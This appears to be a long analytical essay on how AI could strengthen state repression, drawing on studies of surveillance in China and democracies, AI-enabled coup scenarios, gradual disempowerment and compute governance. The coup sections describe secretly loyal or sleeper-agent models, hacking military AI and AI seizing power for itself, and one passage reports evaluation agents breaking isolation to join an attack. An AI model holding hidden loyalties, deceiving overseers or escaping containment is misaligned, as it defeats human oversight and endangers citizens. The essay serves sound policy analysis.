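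The effect on later protest was harder to measure because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. The researchers again used the weather, and found that weather that usually brings people onto the streets produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects how wealthy or modern the cities were.

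The study also contains some of the most direct evidence that AI reduces the labour needed for surveillance. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers afterwards and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs.

Surveillance contracts benefited the companies too. Within two years of their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on surveillance helped pay for the next generation of the technology, a cycle the researchers call an "AI-tocracy".

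Purchase records do not show how police used what they bought. The data on unrest depends on what news organisations report, so in heavily policed places a drop in reporting could look like a drop in protest. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They studied cameras and face-matching software, so their work cannot show what happens when police add a language model that reads messages.

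### Better information and more arrests

Fewer protests could mean that the police deterred people or that they had already locked up the organisers. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, offers a theory of why a dictatorship would choose arrests, and tests it on Chinese counties. In this theory, dictators have trouble telling committed opponents from moderates with milder complaints, since both have reason to hide their views. A government that can't tell them apart does better to spend on welfare and public services, which keep the moderates from protesting. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them costs less than satisfying everyone else.

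Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance programme that local governments completed at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. This phase used no advanced AI, but later phases added street cameras and then facial recognition.

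The differing dates allowed the use of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places with the system to the change over the same period in places without it. By this method, counties that finished the first phase early went on to spend 11.6% more on public security than the others. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending the year before, estimated the difference at 3.6%, and a third estimated it at 6.9%. Spending on welfare and other public goods fell, as the theory predicts.

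Xu used a record of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 to compare arrests in counties that took part in a street-camera pilot with arrests in counties that did not. The cameras were associated with 0.1 more recorded arrests of activists per county per year. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Across all 660 pilot counties, the increase comes to about 66 extra recorded arrests a year.

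By 2017 the gap between the pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that people had learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which. Other counties may also have installed similar cameras by then, which would narrow the gap even if the cameras were as effective as before.

The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on arrests. The spending data end in 2007, about two years after the first phase, and Xu identified the early finishers from awards that the security ministry gave to about 40 prefectures. Those prefectures may simply have had more eager police chiefs. The arrest records omit unreported prisoners, but this would bias the result only if reporting changed differently in the pilot counties.

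The two studies suggest that Chinese police used better information to arrest more opponents, while facial recognition let them recruit fewer officers. The studies cover different years and technologies, so they do not show both effects in the same police force. Nandong argues on theoretical grounds in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can also increase dissent by helping citizens coordinate, if they have access to public information. China heavily restricts that access, which may be one reason why Beraja and colleagues found that surveillance reduced protest.

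### Immigration enforcement and police cameras in democracies

In the United States, private companies supply much of the surveillance technology, and many claims about it rest on contracts or marketing. A contract proves that an agency agreed to pay for a product, but not that the product works or that officers rely on it. In April 2025, for example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help the agency select people for arrest and deportation and track those who left the country.

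The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), a discussion between reporters who cover surveillance, states that ICE uses Palantir software to track and round up immigrants. This is stronger evidence of use than a contract, but it doesn't show what the AI does. Software that puts visa records, addresses and vehicle registrations on one screen saves an officer time even if it contains no AI. If a model ranks people for arrest, its errors matter much more, and neither the contract nor the discussion shows how often that happens or how many arrests result from it.

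Police use of number-plate readers is better documented. Flock Safety, a private company, has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, according to Sania and colleagues. The cameras record passing vehicles, and software reads the plates and checks them against law-enforcement databases, including one run by the FBI. Many of these databases are out of date or contain errors, so a correct reading can still lead officers to stop an innocent driver.

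Much of the concern is about who can search the network. Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police, and each customer owns the data from its cameras. Sania and colleagues cite reports that informal sharing among these customers, local police and federal agencies has let federal agencies get around state laws that restrict access to plate data. Police users must give a reason for each search, but investigators found that many reasons were too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system.

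These are documented weaknesses in a system that police use, so they are stronger evidence than a sales brochure. But plate reading is an old and narrow form of AI. The network is powerful mainly because it has so many cameras and an officer in one town can search records from another. A better model would add little if police could search only the records from their own cameras.

Jason Koebler of the technology outlet 404 Media told The Intercept that agencies use such contractors to avoid warrants they would need if they collected the data themselves. His claim does not establish whether the practice is legal. The Intercept's Sam Biddle said opposition to Flock's cameras now comes from across the political spectrum. Elected officials may therefore have a reason to limit the cameras even where no court requires it.

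In Britain, 13 police forces have used vans that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Auditors from the University of Essex found that officers had wide discretion over when to use the vans and that procedures differed between deployments. The auditors had access that outsiders have rarely had in China or Russia. No specific statute governs the technology, and police rely on a patchwork of recommendations.

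### Comparing democracies with autocracies

Sania and colleagues compared Flock's network and the British vans with systems in China, Russia, Israel and the Netherlands. They expected the features that enable repression to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same features in both.

They examined each of the six systems at ten stages, from the first idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that helped officials expand the state's power to coerce, weaken accountability, maintain safeguards in name only, control information, act against people in advance, or exclude particular groups. They relied on public documents, audits, leaked material and journalism, most of which they read in July and August 2025, so their comparison predates the operations in Anthropic's report.

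The Israeli military said that analysts checked the people whom Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, had identified as militants. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues say that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to confirm that the target was male. The paper classifies this as a safeguard in name only, along with the vague reasons that American police enter for plate searches. In both cases a rule required human judgement, and people satisfied it without exercising much. The consequences were very different, since one check preceded a possible air strike and the other a database search.

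Sania and colleagues also argue that surveillance systems can be dangerous without being centralised. Russian authorities directly control Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro, and a law on biometric data exempts security agencies from its restrictions. Flock's network is decentralised, which they argue makes it hard to regulate because responsibility is divided among the company, the police and thousands of customers.

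Six cases are enough to show that a democracy can build a system with the same weaknesses as an autocracy's, but not how common those weaknesses are or how much repression they cause. The researchers chose only systems with enough public information in English, which favours those that journalists or auditors had already exposed. They also had no comparison group of government AI systems that had caused no trouble, and such systems may share some of the same features, such as linked databases.

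Sania and colleagues recorded the features that enable repression but deliberately left those that prevent it to later research, which is their most important omission. For example, when Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a system to detect welfare fraud, its developers found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others. The city published the results of the pilot, and officials scrapped the system after a series of bias audits. The Chinese authorities have published no pilot results for the police platform in Xinjiang, which explicitly singles out Uyghurs and is still in use. A list of enabling features shows that both systems could discriminate, but not that people in Amsterdam had the access to discover the discrimination and the authority to stop it.

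## Governing without the cooperation of soldiers and officials

A surveillance system can identify a protester, but somebody has to make the arrest, and that person can refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. East Germany had thousands of armed men ready in the city and Stasi files on many of the marchers, but the local commanders held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

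Premise 2 of Argument A includes the claim that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to put policies into practice and workers to produce wealth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that a government cannot badly mistreat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does.

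Officials who refuse an order can matter even when someone else carries it out, because their refusal alerts people outside the government. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening. But the departures caused a public outcry, Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months later.

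### A toy model of refusal

A toy model with invented numbers shows why it matters if machines replace only some of these people. Suppose that an illegal order needs 20 military units, and that each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 comply is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The order fails 88% of the time, even though any single unit will very probably obey. Now suppose the government replaces 15 of the units with machines that always obey. Only five units can still refuse, and the chance of success becomes

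0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the order needs every unit. If any 15 of the 20 human units are enough, it succeeds about 99% of the time without machines. The other is that the units decide independently. If all 20 human units copy whichever of them decides first, the order succeeds 90% of the time without machines. If machines replace 15 of the units, the order still succeeds 90% of the time when the five remaining human units copy only one another, but it is certain to succeed when they copy a machine that has already acted.

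### Why coups depend on expectations

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built his theory of coups on the fact that soldiers watch one another. His book *Seizing power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He rejects the ideas that a coup works like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election within the army, which the more popular side wins. According to War on the Rocks, most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed the likely winner, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

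Invented numbers help here too. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at 0, and gets 2 extra for siding with the government because he prefers it. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he joins it when

10*p* > 10(1 − *p*) + 2

that is, when *p* is above 0.6. An officer who dislikes the plotters will therefore still join them once he thinks they have a better than 60% chance.

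The plotters mainly need to raise that number in everyone's mind at once. Singh calls this "making a fact," Australian Outlook reports. The plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides, often after capturing a radio or television station. In a 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from the book. The plotters call the top commanders together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. The forces can be tiny. Davidson and colleagues mention 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

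Controlling the message does not always make a coup succeed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them. She suspects that a government's legitimacy often decides whether a plotter's message persuades anyone. In the example above, legitimacy can be represented by raising the value the officer places on siding with the government. If that value is 8 instead of 2, he joins only when he thinks the coup has a better than 90% chance of success.

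Machines would change such a contest, because a plotter whose small force is certain to act doesn't need to persuade anyone to go first. Davidson told AXRP that secret control of 10% of a military's AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But if the machines defended the lawful government no matter who seemed to be winning, the bluff that Singh describes would not work on them, and the government would be harder to overthrow than one defended by human soldiers. The danger therefore depends on whom the machines obey and what they do when orders conflict.

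### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues worry that the head of a government, an army or a leading AI company could use AI to stage a coup, and they identify three risk factors.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group. A head of state could offer a respectable justification for asking for this, since he is often the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of the report's scenarios, officials under pressure from a foreign rival buy robot soldiers whose makers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey an illegal order. Writing a better rule is hard, because it would have to specify what the robots do when a court and a president disagree about what the law is.

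This risk factor requires the least technical skill because nobody has to hide anything, but that openness also gives opponents time to resist. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, which clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military, but he was not confident that its text would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one actor while appearing to serve the public or the system's users. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is the chief executive of an AI company whose AI workforce already answers to him. He could have it build a secretly loyal model, which would help build later models with the same loyalty, until an army bought one. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Davidson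 and colleagues concede that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that it would have been hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without coworkers noticing.

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave further reasons to doubt that a secret loyalty would succeed. Someone might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Records of the training data might survive. A modern army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotter's model would have to design them all to stay under the plotter's control despite review by contractors. Davidson thought this might turn out to be impossible. These obstacles make a secret loyalty much less likely than an open one, at least while people still do most of the work of building AI.

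Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI capabilities that others cannot match or inspect. A few companies could gain it because few can afford to train frontier models, the cost of which was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A government could also create it by merging companies into one national project. Within a company, executives might keep dangerous capabilities from most of the staff, and once AI did the research, most of the researchers who now need access would be gone.

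The evidence for exclusive access is mixed. The report notes that only four groups produced the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than 20 have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold a year, which helps latecomers. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI might soon speed up AI research itself. Davidson puts the chance at 40% that the first four months of fully automated research would bring as much progress as three ordinary years, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A rival four months behind would then be too far behind to compete. But the 40% figure is one researcher's forecast, and there is no precedent to check it against.

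Each risk factor makes the others worse. An openly loyal AI workforce inside an AI company can build secret loyalties without any human employee finding out. A president with exclusive access to an expert AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army and whether those systems would really support a coup. Secretly loyal systems can also create exclusive access, because they can work at full strength for the person they serve while giving everyone else poorer results or misleading advice.

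### How a seizure of power might happen

If an army had already deployed autonomous weapons, a head of state could exploit a command structure that put his orders above the law, or a company executive could activate a loyalty secretly built into the weapons. Someone with far better hacking tools than the army's defenders could take over some machines and disable others. Hacking them would be easier if a single company's AI had designed most of them, because they would probably share flaws.

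A company or an official could also build weapons secretly in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. This would not require the army to have robots, but it would require the most powerful AI. Davidson told AXRP that it relies on "the more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

AI could also help with a traditional military coup. In one of the report's scenarios, most commanders consult the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell every commander at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. The system serves the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station, with the advantage that the commanders already trust it.

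In gradual backsliding, an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, often by legal means, as in Venezuela and Hungary. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively against opponents. He could also replace officials in bodies meant to check him, such as an electoral commission, with AI systems that follow his instructions. This seems the most plausible path, because it starts from powers leaders already have and can begin with AI that only does office work. A small part of this substitution has already happened. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition.

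Past coups are a limited guide to the odds. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but rarely in mature democracies. Inkstick Media's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022) reports Singh's view that several countries were vulnerable to recent coups because of earlier successful coups, low economic development, and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. On that record, the United States should be among the safest countries. Davidson and colleagues argue that it is safe largely because its soldiers would refuse to take part, so the record is little help in estimating the risk from an army that no longer needs them.

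The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that rebroadcast another interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years at 10%, or about 0.35% a year if spread evenly. This is an informed guess, and it should be lower for anyone who doubts that armies will give control of their weapons to fully autonomous systems.

### Counting the copies

The report also estimates how many AI workers one company could control. It uses a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second, and a company gets useful work from about 40% of that capacity:

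10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ FLOP per second

Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If AI could do as much as a person with the same amount of computation, the number of human-equivalent copies would lie between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. On that basis, the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. Even the lower figure exceeds the US federal government's civilian workforce of two to three million.

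The two ends of this range differ by a factor of 10,000, entirely because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. The calculation also assumes that AI will match skilled people for the same amount of computation, which is its most doubtful assumption. It further assumes that the company uses all its chips for this workforce and none to serve customers or train new models. Still, a plotter wouldn't need 10 billion assistants, so a large error wouldn't matter much if the AI were good enough.

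The estimate is stronger evidence that AI could replace analysts and clerks than that it could replace soldiers, because a copy in a data centre can't guard a bridge. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They accept that matching people at every physical task will require significant technical progress in robotics.

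### What has changed since 2025

Davidson and colleagues stressed in April 2025 that all three risk factors required AI far more advanced than any then available. By late 2026 AI had moved closer to what they described, most clearly in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

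Access to the most dangerous capabilities has narrowed too. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself, to its staff, a few customers and selected partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026. Letting defenders repair their systems first is sensible, and it makes a coup by hacking harder. It also lets private companies decide which institutions can defend themselves against the best tools. Neither case is exclusive access in the report's sense, since several companies have such models and outsiders can use some of them.

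The military side has changed less. No army has replaced its infantry with autonomous machines, and the paths to power that depend on a robot army remain hypothetical. An AI office workforce that obeys one leader and AI-assisted democratic backsliding are both nearer prospects.

### Would the plotter control the AI?

An AI system able to seize a country for its owner might keep the country for itself. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a version of this objection with Davidson. An executive who gives a model a secret loyalty has just learned that models can hide their aims, so he should wonder whether it is also deceiving him. Even a 5% chance of that ought to deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

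Davidson replied that being able to deceive is different from being inclined to. The company could train the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own tests that the model had not been trained on. Filan pointed out that a plotter would also have to push his AI into the army faster than a cautious company would, which would increase the damage if he had misjudged it. Davidson agreed that this gave some grounds for hope.

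The objection explains why a careful person might not attempt a coup, but it offers little protection against an overconfident one. A president who wrongly believes that his robot army is loyal can still use it to abolish the legislature. The machines may later remove him, but that would not restore the constitution.

The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule by threatening people and by inspiring loyalty to the nation or the party. Neither method works on an autonomous AI agent, which has no fear of prison and can only simulate devotion. Such an agent could also copy itself beyond the country's borders. AI would also leave many citizens without useful work and angry at the government.

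Part of the answer is that a ruler needs a machine to obey, whether or not it feels loyal. Engineers who can train a system to follow orders reliably do not need to threaten it. Kulveit and colleagues say AI appeals to governments partly because, if they can control it, it does not take bribes, build a rival power base or object on grounds of conscience. Veitch also stresses that condition, and a hacking evaluation run by OpenAI gives dictators reason to worry about it. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

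Veitch's argument is therefore strong evidence that an AI dictatorship would not be perfectly secure, but it offers less reassurance to the people living under one, because a ruler can arrest thousands of opponents before his systems fail. Unemployed citizens may also be less of a threat than Veitch expects, because a strike loses its force when the economy runs without the strikers.

### Can rivals and open models keep power spread out?

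If many companies have similar AI, and anyone can download a model that is only slightly worse, a plotter's opponents will have capable AI too. They could use it to look for hidden loyalties, defend computer networks and expose a leader's strategy. The spread of near-frontier developers since 2020 and the falling cost of catching up both support this objection. Theft might spread the models further.

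Davidson and colleagues reply that companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and that this delay would matter more if AI research accelerated. That reply depends on the same uncertain forecast as before. Davidson gave a better answer on AXRP, about singular loyalty. If the government owns the military robots and installs software that obeys the president, opponents can't install their own AI in them, however good it is. Similarly, if a government office has the legal authority to issue permits or freeze accounts, outsiders can use their own models to criticise its decisions but not to make them.

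Diffusion therefore defends well against exclusive access but poorly against loyal systems inside the state. It can also help attackers, since a small group with a powerful open model could disrupt a government without the backing of any company or army.

### States that stop needing their citizens

People could also lose control of the state without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. When they wrote, pay for labour had stayed at around 60% of US national income for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, that dependence ends, and the deliberate controls may weaken too.

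The argument about the state is that governments had reason to build schools and extend political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to do either. If machines replace police and soldiers, governments can suppress protest more easily. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may find the law too complicated to use. Governments would adopt these systems anyway, because they are cheaper and rival states are adopting them.

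These changes could look like good government for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve and elections continue. But ministers rely on AI advice that nobody can properly check, and they face fewer consequences each year for ignoring voters. In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, the state serves only itself and people may lose even basic freedoms.

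This slow process could happen without anyone wanting a dictatorship, even if each AI system does exactly what its employer asks. Rules that stop AI systems from joining a coup would therefore not prevent the slow process, which could also make a sudden coup easier. Davidson and colleagues warn that a government with large revenues from AI would become less accountable to its citizens, who would then find a coup harder to resist.

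The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Saudi Arabia fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than the paper's own, because its citizens get free health care and pay no income tax but cannot vote in national elections.

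Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that does not come from wages. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what would happen if hardly anyone did. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments pay them generously, largely because they vote. But this happens in countries where other people's labour still matters, and no country has had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work is not needed.

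The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. Voters might interrupt it, since a slow decline gives them years to object while governments still need their work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn politicians and public opinion against any slowdown. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

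*Position* recommends passing its token tax early, before governments lose the incentive to look after their people. The tax would fund support for people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, which is the condition the paper warns about. Citizens would still need some way to make the government spend the money on them.

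## When safety and security measures add to state power

Some proposals for preventing catastrophe would give governments far more power than any AI rule now in force. One of the most ambitious is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is mostly not about AI. Bostrom argued that new technology might one day make universal surveillance necessary for survival.

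### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

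- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

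In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 of them, and the police have to stop every one before they act. Bostrom calls this preventive policing. He says global governance would also be needed, because a country that refused to watch its citizens could let one of them kill people anywhere in the world. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy.

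Bostrom illustrates the idea with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

He also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means jailing 800,000 innocent people. Even this ratio requires a system that wrongly flags only one person in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the earlier false-alarm example.

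Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not say that anyone should build the panopticon. He says the hypothesis gives one reason for more surveillance, to be weighed against other reasons he leaves aside. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. Critics sometimes omit these caveats. When the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* described his plan as a cure for everything, a commenter quoted them in reply. The investor Peter Thiel has attacked the paper as a recipe for tyrannical world government.

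Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. A state can't build a mass surveillance system in the days between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so it would have to build one in advance and leave it on standby. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. As a partial remedy, he proposes "structured transparency", a design in which several independent bodies must consent before the system runs and officials see only the information they need.

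Bostrom's hypothesis supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. But a necklace that records everything would also record union meetings, and the limit would last only as long as the people in charge observed it. Bostrom suggests more modest first steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

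### Crises as an opportunity for governments

Luke Kemp (2021) argues in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis, and that citizens of democracies should be wary of this tendency. If he is right, governments are least likely to keep Bostrom's system narrow during the disasters that would justify it.

After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency. Within weeks the police had used it to confine about two dozen climate activists to their homes during a UN summit. The emergency lasted almost two years, and when it ended a new law made several of its powers permanent.

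Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where leaders could easily declare an emergency. Countries that write strong emergency powers into their constitutions may differ in other ways, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths. An earthquake also differs from a weapon, which somebody might use again the following week. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that a stronger executive at least makes people safer.

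In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers how long a tyranny could last. Hitler's regime survived less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan suspects this was partly luck. He explains in *What the Future Holds*, published on Bet On It, that a totalitarian state needs successors who believe in the system, but as long as freer countries exist, it must expose those successors to outside ideas or fall behind. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan therefore fears both moves towards world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession. An AI system that enforced a dead ruler's wishes would be such a technology.

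On his blog, Bet On It, Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Spread evenly, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year. He concedes the figure is a guess and says he has never lost sleep over the scenario. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, ranks the problem below the most urgent ones because such a regime would require several unlikely steps.

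Bostrom and Caplan disagree mainly about the relative size of two risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance cuts the chance of devastation this century from 2% to 1% but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 0.5% to 2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the surveillance makes things worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, but they depend on the measure, and most of the measures that governments and researchers propose for AI are much narrower than making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

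### Reporting large training runs

The mildest measure requires developers to tell the government when they train a very large model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why regulators start with computing power. Officials can detect a large data centre and count its chips, and they can deny chips to particular buyers because only a few firms make the most advanced ones. They can't control algorithms in the same way because anyone can copy them.

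President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

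A company training a large model has to tell officials that it is doing so, how it protects the model and what its safety tests found, but not what anyone typed into it. Training a model this large costs millions of dollars, so the duty falls on few companies. Mali's phone-surveillance platform, by contrast, collects the calls and messages of ordinary people. The claim that AI safety rules amount to mass surveillance is therefore weak here.

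An administration could still abuse the reports. It might leak a company's plans to a better-connected rival, or burden a critic's firm with requests for more information. A statute could limit this by fixing the threshold and the list of facts to report, forbidding other uses of the information, and letting companies appeal to a court. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from controls and reviewing the controls periodically.

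### Checking customers and tracking chips

Few developers own all the chips they use, so some proposals put duties on the cloud companies that rent out chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would resemble those banks make on people who open accounts.

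Under such a rule, the cloud company, and sometimes the government, would know who is renting computing power and how much. The rule would also give both a way to refuse service. An official could quietly warn a provider about an opposition party or a human-rights group, which might never learn why it lost its account. To limit this risk, the rule could apply only to very large rentals, and the provider could release identity records to officials only under a court order. A refused customer would need to hear the reason and be able to contest it.

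Banks file more suspicious-activity reports than the US Treasury has had the staff to read. Language models can read the rest, so a broad reporting duty that seemed harmless when officials ignored most reports can become an effective means of surveillance.

The privacy risk grows if officials want to know what customers do with a finished model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. They expect controls on inference, which means running a model to answer requests, to be more invasive than controls on training. Checking inference can mean reading people's requests, and then monitoring a data centre does become monitoring citizens. AI companies already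 do some of this to catch misuse, which is how Anthropic found the operators in its threat report. A law that made the companies pass everything suspicious to the police would turn this private safeguard into a state one.

Tracking a chip reveals less. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres:

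200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The Chip Security Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Such checks can show that someone has smuggled a chip to another continent, but not what the chip is computing.

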